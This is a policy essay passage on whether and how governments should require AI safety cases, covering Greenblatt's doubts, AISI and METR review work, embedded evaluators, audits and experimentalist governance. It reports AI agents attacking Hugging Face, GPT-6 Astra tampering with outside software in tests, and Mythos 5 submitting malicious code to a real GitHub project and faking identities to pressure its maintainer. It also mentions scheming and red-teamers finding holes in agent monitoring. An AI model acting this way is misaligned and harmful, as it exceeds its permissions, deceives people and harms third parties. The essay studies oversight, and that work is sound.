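In 2025, Greenblatt questioned whether companies could ever write adequate "high-assurance" safety cases in time. These would show that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. As an illustration, he set the limit at a 0.25% chance over the company's whole lifetime. If a company built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at almost all mental work, he thought the company had less than a 20% chance of producing such a case.

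He first argued that a thief who copied the model could use it without the developer's safeguards, so the developer would have to protect it against the best-resourced state hackers. He doubted that any developer could do this within four years without crippling its own work.

The company would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers. Greenblatt thought current tests could not provide enough evidence. Even if all the evidence were favorable, which he considered unlikely, he might still put the chance of scheming at about 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would require a further argument that the risk was about twelve times smaller. Monitoring and other outside controls might help, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that they could not reduce the risk even tenfold without placing an unacceptable burden on the company.

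On optimistic assumptions, he estimated that earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of work to the research. Five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases themselves, since a company would have to know they were not sabotaging the research.

Finally, Greenblatt expected companies to go ahead without an adequate safety case, because waiting could take many years and would end a company's chances of competing. He often wouldn't want a relatively careful company to stop, since it could use its systems to reduce the risks created by others. He also thought governments were unlikely to force a halt in the time available. He therefore preferred research that analyses risk and produces evidence of danger that outsiders can understand. He worried that people were designing safety case tests whose bad results would not change what anyone did.

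Critics of an early requirement have to add the claim that writing weak cases would train people to accept bad arguments, because Greenblatt does not make it. They can argue that a reviewer who sees only inadequate cases, and cannot stop a release, will start to judge each one against the others and forget what an adequate case would need. A weak standard could then become the accepted one.

The reply depends on the reviewer's task. If she must accept or reject each case, and rejection would halt a major company, she will be under great pressure to lower her standards. If she only has to comment, she can write "this does not justify release" every time, and those comments would be the kind of understandable evidence of danger that Greenblatt wants. He also allows that someone more optimistic about regulation could disagree, and that a company might reasonably use safety cases to direct its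 own safety work. His doubts apply least to narrower cases like Larch's, which covers one kind of misuse of a much less capable model.

Events in 2026 support his view that companies will not bind themselves to wait. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. He also looks right so far about governments, since none of the laws described earlier makes a release depend on a safety argument.

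Greenblatt's worry that bad results would not change companies' behavior now looks too pessimistic. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The pause was far shorter than the years Greenblatt had in mind, though. These decisions also support his preference for evidence of danger over arguments for safety, because OpenAI was responding to an incident and to test results.

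Companies have become more willing to talk about slowing down together, which Greenblatt saw little sign of in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed it was necessary to "pace the frontier". Neither statement obliges a company to stop if it can't show that a model is safe. The technical part of Greenblatt's argument is still untested, because no developer has yet had to show that a system as capable as those he describes stays below a limit like 0.25%.

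## The view that capacity can be built without a mandate

Even without a law that makes developers write safety cases, people can learn to judge whether a model is safe. They can test models, review the risk reports companies already publish, or audit the companies. Supporters of this approach agree that such skills take years to build, and many share the worry about weak safety cases. They see less risk in practising informally, because nobody gets stuck with a bad format. A nonprofit that dislikes how it reviewed one report can change its method for the next, but a format written into law stays until a legislature or agency changes it.

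Suppose Larch's developer lets a government institute test the model, sends its risk report to a nonprofit and hires an auditor. The institute could run a bigger trial than the company's, which had 60 volunteers. The nonprofit could ask why the trial left out trained microbiologists, and the auditor could check whether the company ran the tests its own policy promised. Together they would probably find most of the faults in the safety case. But the developer might never have to explain why this evidence shows that Larch is safe to release, and nobody outside the company would have the job of judging the explanation.

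Under this approach, a state can still require audits or basic reporting without prescribing a safety case, and some of the proposals below depend on such laws.

### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AISI has tested frontier models before release since 2023, though no law requires developers to take part. Google DeepMind has worked with it from the start. Isaac and Larter (2025) announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company would also share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research.

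Testers learn to find out what a model can do when pushed and what it does without being asked. In April 2026, AISI found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Developers sometimes give AISI versions with fewer safeguards. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra before release with the company's cyber filters off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software that others rely on.

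A test that went wrong in July 2026 may have taught the institute more. Kumari (2026) describes it in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The model was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The attack failed. AISI and Anthropic investigated and published their findings in October. AISI found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it could hurt a real person and carried on, and that its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

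An official who worked on that investigation would know a lot about how a test environment can fail, and would probably ask better questions about the next developer's tests. But AISI receives a model to test, and the developer does not have to give it an argument. In the Larch case, this work would train her to examine the trial behind sub-claim 2, but would give her little practice at asking whether 10 percentage points was the right threshold or whether the sub-claims together support the top claim.

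### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how they behave, has come closest to reviewing a safety case. Its list of publications shows five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe.

The first example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was an experiment for both the company and its outside reviewer, METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues said they were writing it "as practice" for obligations Anthropic might later adopt under its own safety policy. They concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues reviewed the report internally. Anthropic also sent METR redacted and unredacted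 drafts and other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This arrangement would not have stopped a less honest developer from leaving out awkward material.

METR's May 2026 review best shows what such work can teach. It covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. Its sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.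 The argument also overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

METR said it would likely have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields. METR therefore judged whether the system was safe separately from whether the document showed it, which QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence did not do with the Nimrod. It did so without a statute, a regulator or an agreed format.

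The review also came after the model's release, and part of the later evidence was that nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field, which a reviewer deciding before release could not have used. With only the report's evidence, she would have had to object to a release that turned out to be low-risk in this respect, or approve it on an argument she thought inadequate. METR did not face that choice. Its criticism affected the wording of a report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of a draft it had already seen.

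What gets reviewed matters as much as how well it is reviewed. Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, and METR published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research about 10 and 12 weeks later. METR lists no review of the section on chemical and biological weapons. That section disclosed that Anthropic's filters against helping with such weapons had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR also relies on material that outsiders cannot check. For the February report, this included internal tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says the reviewers did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of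 the published report.

METR's other work is closer to the harder safety cases that will depend on outside controls, and it provides practice that reviewing inability arguments doesn't. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

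METR has also written its own risk assessments. For a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot resembles the "risk case" that Buhl and colleagues suggested a regulator might commission, except that METR depended on the four companies agreeing to take part.

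METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and computing credits. This is better than a fee that depends on a favourable verdict, but a reviewer who needs a company's permission to see its next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

Outsiders can review published safety documents without anyone's permission. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its stated aim was to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, without evaluating the models. Universities could train many people this way at little cost, but the students would see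 only what companies had decided to publish.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised to follow. Anthropic's arrangement began in October with six METR employees, who received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

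METR has unusually good publication terms for an outside reviewer. Anthropic gave up the right to block its assessments, though it can ask for the removal of narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators on a tier between the two receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

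These evaluators could learn things that no filed document would contain, such as which objections a company's researchers raised before a release and which of those objections managers ignored. They could examine a biological trial while there was still time to enlarge it. Feakins and colleagues want safety work to run throughout development, and an evaluator inside the company can see whether it does more easily than an official who receives a report on launch day.

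Anthropic compared giving independent researchers employee-level access with banking, where supervisors place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against the company, because big banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and John Strand, of Black Hills Information Security, hoped it would become standard industry-wide.

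Most of what the six evaluators learn will stay with METR, Anthropic and the readers of their reports. Officials will learn from it only if governments hire such people or work alongside them. The evaluators also have no power to delay a release, and nobody has to give them an argument that the model is safe.

### Audits and competing private regulators

Audit laws would train a larger group of people. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual compliance audits from 2028. California's legislature passed two related bills in 2026. According to Lehane, who endorsed both for OpenAI as they went to the governor, SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates registration, independence, transparency and accountability rules for AI auditors. He said OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, so that the same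 standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information applied nationwide.

These measures address a shortage, since a safety case regime would also need qualified reviewers whom developers cannot hand-pick. But a compliance auditor usually checks whether a company did what the law or its own policy required. If Larch's developer had promised to run a trial with 60 volunteers, and ran one, an auditor could pass it without noticing that 60 was too few. Auditors trained mainly on this kind of work might end up following paper trails, like the railway auditors described to Lord Cullen's inquiry.

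Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since worked in the White House, proposed a system with more room for judgement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Governments would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers, and developers could choose whether to join. A developer certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by customers who misused its models. If someone used Larch to make a weapon, for example, the victims could not sue a certified developer for that misuse.

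Several such bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball takes no position on which method is best, because he wants to test them. One body could demand a safety case while another relied on resident inspectors, and a government could compare the results before writing either method into law. He recognises that the bodies might compete by being lenient and proposes safeguards against it. The danger is still serious, because developers choose whether to join, and the legal protection is worth most to the companies with the most to fear from lawsuits.

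Ball also doubts that a single model is the right thing to regulate. He notes that developers now change their models almost weekly and that future systems might keep learning all the time. He would have regulators look at the company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Frequent updates could make a safety case outdated well before its expiry date, and reviewers would have trouble deciding which changes called for a new one.

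### Building the office before writing the rules

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, offer a different reason to hold off on detailed requirements. They think AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within about ten years, and that early rules might be bad ones because nobody yet knows what rules it will need. But institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They want governments to pay for skilled staff, secure ways of collecting information and flexible legal powers now, and to put off heavier regulation until clearly needed. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost and companies almost none.

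Their list of measures includes reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and both voluntary and mandatory government testing. This goes some way beyond a purely voluntary scheme. A duty to submit a safety case for comment could count as one of their reporting requirements if it burdened developers very little. But Larch's cases took up 7.5% of the safety team's time, which is hard to call negligible.

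Officials also need live questions to practise on. Without them, they will learn slowly even if they have salaries and legal powers. Testing real models partly meets this need, as AISI has shown, and Winter and Bullock's reporting requirements could also supply documents. How much officials learned from those documents would depend on whether companies had to justify their conclusions or could simply list what they had done.

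### What happened when companies could say no

The arrangement with AISI broke down for a time in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and the Financial Times reported that it had not given AISI the model beforehand, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The report is probably right, though Anthropic gave no public explanation and The Next Web had not verified it independently. The British government did not dispute it in its press statement, which said that AISI continued to work closely with partners "including Anthropic" and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

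The missing model was an important one to test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Testers need the looser version to find out what the model can do in those fields. Anthropic did give it to comparable American organisations, according to the Financial Times.

Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. On 12 October the British government said it had secured continued access. Asked whether this would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence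 of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The gap lasted only weeks, and AISI kept testing OpenAI's models for part of it. But the gap came just as the most capable models were arriving, and neither British officials nor the public had any right to an explanation. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". A committee of the British Parliament wants to establish AISI in law, according to Mondaq's overview of AI regulation in September 2026. Even a British law might not override a request from Washington to American companies, unless it made access a condition of selling in Britain.

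American testers had the opposite problem, because companies were willing to cooperate but the government was not. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models before release. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he was appointed. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months, MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

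According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, the centre, since renamed, still had no permanent head in November and was still not publishing. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Accounts differ on how much of the work stopped. The Wall Street Journal said CAISI was still evaluating models internally in June, while Ball wrote that month that staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos.

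This is weaker evidence for a mandate than it looks. OpenAI was lobbying to preserve CAISI's role, and the disruption came from the executive branch, which would probably also employ the people reviewing compulsory safety cases. If a law required developers to file safety cases with an office like CAISI, the White House could still dismiss the office's director and stop it from publishing. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the centre a permanent legal basis, as Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed, and a larger budget. The centre currently gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

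Ball's complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* is harder for supporters of informal schemes to answer. He argued that the administration's "voluntary" testing programme had become compulsory licensing in practice. The government had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, but nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get permission. A developer facing unstated requirements learns nothing about what evidence is missing. Ball still thinks people will work out good practice only through real-world experience. A published duty to justify a release could be less of a burden than unwritten demands from officials.

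The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has not settled whether capacity can be built without a mandate. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It may bring outside review to companies that had done little of it, and give auditors some work before the Illinois law takes effect. But it is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

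Supporters of voluntary schemes can point out that these schemes have produced most of the existing review experience. AISI had been testing models for more than two years when California's law took effect. METR's reviewers publicly criticised real arguments about catastrophic risk when no American law required developers to publish such arguments. Embedded evaluators have more access than any current law would give an outsider.

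The experience is uneven, however. All five of METR's reviews of risk reports concern Anthropic, which was already willing to write them. Anthropic's staff wrote the first report as practice for obligations the company might later impose on itself, so the prospect of a requirement may explain part of the voluntary effort. Lehane, speaking for a company that has taken part in much of this work, says the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Companies that don't volunteer never have to expose a weak argument, and their arguments may be the ones that most need review.

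| Route | Access | Independence | Continuity | Must anyone argue that the model is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government testing** | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Testers work for the state, but companies decide what to submit and governments can interfere | In Britain since 2023, with an interruption in September 2026; the US centre has lost two directors and stopped publishing | No |
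| **METR's reviews** | Risk reports and some internal evidence | No payment, but access depends on the developer | Five reviews since October 2025, all of Anthropic's reports | Anthropic does so by choice |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Free to publish, with limited redactions | At Anthropic since October 2026, with no law behind it; OpenAI has promised the same | No |
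| **Audit laws** | Enough to check compliance | California's AB 1405 sets rules for auditors | Annual in Illinois from 2028 | Not in a compliance audit |
| **Ball's private bodies** | Whatever each body asks of its members | Government oversight, but developers choose whether to join | Only a proposal | Members must meet a standard of care, which could include a safety case |

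## The view that a requirement should be provisional and revised from experience

A government could require developers to file safety cases now and commit, in the same law, to revising the requirement after a fixed time. People who favour this expect the first version of the requirement to be as flawed as the first safety cases, and worry mainly that nobody will go back and fix it. They would therefore decide in advance what date or event will trigger the review and how officials will learn enough to do it well.

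Research on experimentalist governance and on planned adaptation supports making a requirement provisional and revising it from experience. Both fields draw on subjects such as water, air pollution and aviation, so applying them to AI safety cases takes some guesswork.

### The four steps of experimentalist governance

*Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) describes industries in which companies don't know how dangerous their work is, because new products and suppliers interact in ways nobody foresaw. Much regulation assumes that companies do know and that officials have to get the information out of them. Frontier AI looks similar to the industries in the paper, since neither developers nor officials have an established way to show that a highly capable model is safe. For such cases Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia University, and his various co-authors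 recommend experimentalist governance, in which a central body sets broad goals, lets those it regulates choose how to meet them, compares their results and revises the goals accordingly.

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, trace these four steps in European water law. In 2000 the EU replaced seven detailed directives with one that told member states to achieve "good" water status by 2015 and left much of the meaning of "good" to be settled later. Each government could choose how to meet that goal. In return, governments had to report regularly to the European Commission, which compared their progress against shared benchmarks. National officials also met in working groups to write technical guidance based on what countries were already doing. They treated the guidance as provisional and reorganised the groups as they learned what worked.

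The comparison makes up for some of what the regulator doesn't know. An official who can't say how best to measure a river's health can still ask why two neighbouring countries measure it differently, and have each country's specialists question the other's. Similarly, a reviewer who isn't sure how large a laboratory trial should be could ask why one AI developer used 60 volunteers and another used 300.

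EU law on environmental impact assessments is a closer parallel to safety cases, because it also requires a document justifying a project. Under a 1985 directive, governments must have certain projects assessed before authorising them. Early assessments often paid too little attention to alternatives, such as a different site. The Commission, which reports on the directive every five years, saw this as a major weakness, and the EU then required developers to describe the main alternatives they had studied and explain their choice. A rule on safety cases could improve in the same way if reviewers kept finding the same omission and legislators then required companies to correct it.

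This record is mixed, though. One scholar quoted by Sabel and Zeitlin called the directive among the worst implemented pieces of environmental law, while others saw signs that it had changed some decisions. *An institutionalist view on experimentalist governance* is more doubtful about the method. It argues that the EU's regional development spending, known as Cohesion Policy, formally has the same cycle, but that long-running disputes about the policy's value suggest the link from experience to better policy is blocked. Sabel and Simon (2011), in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, did not claim that any of the schemes they favoured had proved better than the alternatives, since experience was limited or nobody had studied it thoroughly.

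### Why companies would cooperate

Comparison fails if the participants don't take it seriously. Sabel and Zeitlin say that people who face no penalty may ignore their peers' recommendations, participate only superficially, or manipulate what they report. The usual remedy is a penalty default, a harsh fallback rule that applies unless the parties work out something better.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in contract law in 1989. If a contract doesn't say who pays for a failed delivery, a court can limit the seller's liability to losses the seller could have foreseen. The rule is meant to make the party with the information disclose it, in this case by giving a buyer who stands to lose far more than usual a reason to say so during negotiations.

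Regulators can also use penalty defaults. Under the American Endangered Species Act, a builder can't develop land where endangered species live without first agreeing a conservation plan with local stakeholders. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) discusses five penalty defaults in American environmental law. In Europe, regulators, ministries, power companies and consumer groups met in Florence from 1998 to settle how electricity would cross borders. When the talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use its competition powers. Those powers work case by case and after the fact, so they could not have produced the detailed rules the industry needed, but the companies preferred a compromise to facing them.

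For safety cases, the fallback might be that a developer who fails to file a serious case can't release its next model until an outside assessor has examined it. This would be slow and clumsy, so most companies would rather write a decent safety case. Sabel and Simon say that heavy sanctions for unintended harm make people hide information, so experimentalist regulators tend to save them for failing to plan or report. Larch's developer should therefore face the fallback for concealing a trial, but not for admitting that it has no estimate of how many people try to make biological weapons. If admitting gaps in the evidence were risky, developers would stop disclosing them in their safety cases.

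### Planned adaptation and sunset clauses

Governments often fail to keep their promises to revisit rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 initiatives by American federal bodies to review existing rules, mostly on the environment, health and safety. Only five qualified as planned adaptation, which requires both an advance commitment to re-evaluate a rule and a systematic effort to produce new evidence to inform the re-evaluation. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. In other cases, agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence or, like the highway safety agency, studied the effects of rules but apparently did not change them.

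Air quality regulation was the best example they found. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its main pollution standards every five years. The EPA has missed this schedule, and it started several reviews only after people sued. Yet between 1980 and 2010 it changed its standard for airborne particles three times. It was first concerned with visible black smoke, then with particles under 10 micrometres across, and later with those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness. Congress helped by paying for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews.

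The agency had therefore learned what to measure as well as how strict to be. Similarly, a first rule on safety cases might focus on whether a model helps untrained people in a laboratory, and reviewers might later find that the rule should have covered trained microbiologists.

McCray and colleagues noticed that the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies, usually from Congress. Officials worried that changing their minds would look weak, and said they had no money to re-examine old rules. Companies may also prefer a poor but stable rule to one that disrupts their plans. In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. The researchers also thought scheduled reviews encouraged research, because few people will pay to study a question the government treats as closed.

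The idea has spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference where participants discussed it for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. One speaker, Oye (2016), described adaptive licensing of drugs in *Lessons of the Past*. A regulator approves a drug earlier, but conditionally and for a limited group of patients, then monitors them closely and adjusts the licence.

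A sunset clause is a cruder way to prompt revision. It makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which forces legislators to reconsider the law but gives them no new evidence about it. The law may also lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. In autumn 2025, an American law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed for several weeks because Congress had not renewed it in time. If a duty to file safety cases had a sunset clause, companies that disliked the duty could end it just by delaying its renewal.

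A rule that tightens automatically gives companies the opposite incentive, because stalling leaves them with a stricter rule. In *Statutory Hammers*, Lipton recommends that Congress use strong defaults of this general kind, arguing that lawsuits now often stop American agencies' rules from ever taking effect.

### An example: two years of safety cases for comment

Suppose a legislature provisionally requires each large developer to submit a safety case six weeks before releasing a frontier model, and a government office to reply within four weeks. The developer can release the model whatever the office says, much as in the advisory stage that Buhl and colleagues proposed. The law also sets out what happens over the next two years.

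| When | What happens | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | The law sets a broad goal: the developer must state how much risk a release would add and explain why that is acceptable. It prescribes no particular test. | Developers find out which of their claims they can't support. |
| **At each release** | The office publishes its objections, leaving out dangerous details and trade secrets. | Reviewers get practice, rival developers see the objections, and researchers see what evidence is missing. |
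| **Months 12 and 20** | A separate panel compares the cases from all the developers. | Officials learn which gaps everyone shares and which ones somebody has already filled. |
| **Month 24** | A higher standard, written into the original law, takes effect unless the office publishes reasons for keeping the old one or adopting another. | Legislators learn whether the higher standard is achievable and whether it would catch the faults reviewers have been finding. |

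The higher standard might require a developer to answer every published objection before release and to rely only on trials large enough to rule out a result above its own threshold. Larch's trial was too small to meet the second requirement. If the success rates stayed the same, the company would need about 360 volunteers instead of 60 to bring the top of the confidence interval down to its threshold of 10 percentage points.

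A company might think the bigger trial a waste of money, perhaps because success on harmless stand-in procedures is weak evidence about real weapons. It would have two years to produce evidence for that view, and a good reason to, since the bigger trial would otherwise become compulsory. If the panel agreed, the office could cite the panel's findings and choose a different standard. Under an ordinary law, the company could keep its doubts to itself and continue running small trials.

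The design would also let reviewers discover their own mistakes before anyone gets hurt, which they usually can't do. Larch's safety case forecasts that the model will stay below the 10-point line until 30 June 2027. On that date, the office could test Larch again with the tools in use by then. If the model had crossed the line, the company and the reviewer who had accepted its safety case would both learn that the forecast was wrong. After two years, the office would have a record of how often developers' forecasts were right and how far off the wrong ones were.

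The office could defeat the scheme by publishing one sentence each time saying that the higher standard would be premature. The law could require it to respond to the panel's findings and let outsiders sue if it didn't. Lawsuits got the EPA to start overdue reviews, but they are slow, and companies could also sue to stop the higher standard.

### When the method works

Sabel and Zeitlin think experimentalist governance needs two conditions. Policymakers must recognise that they don't know how to reach their goals, and no single party can be strong enough to impose its own solution. The first condition seems to hold for frontier AI, at least among the people who write about safety cases. The second holds only in part, because officials need the developers' knowledge to write a workable standard, but developers don't need officials to release models. A penalty default would give officials some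 leverage if the companies believed a government would hold back a leading company's next model.

The duty also has to go beyond writing a safety case. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen describe Lori Bennear's study of 14 states, including Massachusetts, that made factories plan how to prevent pollution. Toxic releases fell by 30%, but only for the first six years after each state passed its law. Sabel and his co-authors think the improvement faded because the factories had no duty to carry out the plans or report the results. Developers who had to write safety cases but received no feedback on them might also make some early improvements and then stop.

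Norway's offshore oil industry shows what can happen when a regulator deals with each company separately. The country's Petroleum Safety Authority is independent and widely admired. But in May 2010 gas surged into a well in the Gullfaks field, and it would have caused a catastrophe if a favourable wind hadn't dispersed it. The incident stemmed from failures in how the operator and its suppliers handled information, which closely resembled those behind a near miss at the Snorre A platform in 2004. The regulator had monitored the big operators one by one, without building a system through which they could learn from each other's incidents. It had the information for a comparison like the one in the example, but no process for making one.

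### Objections from the nature of frontier AI

The panel would have only six or so developers to compare, while EU water officials had more than two dozen countries. Worse, the AI developers use similar tests, so comparing their cases won't reveal a mistake they all make, such as failing to mention trained microbiologists. The panel would do better to compare parts of cases, such as how each company allows for improvements after release, and to compare those parts with results from outside testers like AISI and METR. To find shared blind spots, the office could commission a "risk case" from outsiders, as Buhl and colleagues suggested.

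Secrecy is harder to get around. Full peer review would require engineers at one company to read and criticise another's safety case. Companies would object to giving away their methods, and governments would object to circulating details of biological tests. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen found similar reluctance in other industries, where strong companies don't want to reveal their techniques to competitors and weak ones don't want to expose their faults. One answer is for companies to share information only with the regulator, which then passes on the lessons. American nuclear plants report unexpected events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which warns other operators, so a failed valve at one plant leads the rest to check theirs. A scheme at airlines in the United States offers staff lenient treatment for reporting their own departures from procedure. An AI office could similarly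 tell all developers that a kind of monitoring had failed, without naming the company. This would spread the lessons, but only the office's staff could judge whether they were the right ones, and they would be the least experienced people involved.

Two years is also a long time in AI, and by month 24 the office might be enforcing a standard that suited models nobody used any more. A serious incident, or a model crossing a new capability threshold, could bring the scheduled review forward. Aviation works this way. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to go to every civil aviation accident, and transport authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Officials could also update guidance more often than the law, as the water officials did. But some of the evidence, including a trial with 360 people, takes time to gather whatever the schedule. McCray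 and colleagues thought a cycle longer than five years might be adequate for air pollution. A faster cycle for AI would leave officials revising rules on thin evidence.

Experimentation is least attractive when one failure could kill thousands of people. Sabel and Simon recognise that catastrophic risks need different treatment, and say that regulators of industries with such risks concentrate on small warning signs. AI has had some, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and an office could require developers to report such incidents. But a nuclear plant has to meet demanding requirements before it starts up and its operators begin learning from small events, while the two-year design has no such minimum.

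Supporters can reply that the design doesn't allow developers to do anything they can't already do, because no current law makes a release wait for approval. This is a good answer to people who want no requirement, but a poor one to people who think the most dangerous models need a regulator's acceptance now. A legislature could try to satisfy both groups by having reviewers only comment on models like Larch, and requiring their acceptance once a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI already treats some of its models as past that point, so reviewers might have to make binding decisions on the hardest cases in the first month, without any practice.

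### Revision duties in existing AI rules

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep their Model Reports up to date, but officials have a looser duty to revise the code itself. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code "as appropriate", without setting a date. The Commission must report on how the whole Act is working by August 2029, and every four years after that. As of December 2026, the safety chapter still appears to be the original July 2025 text.

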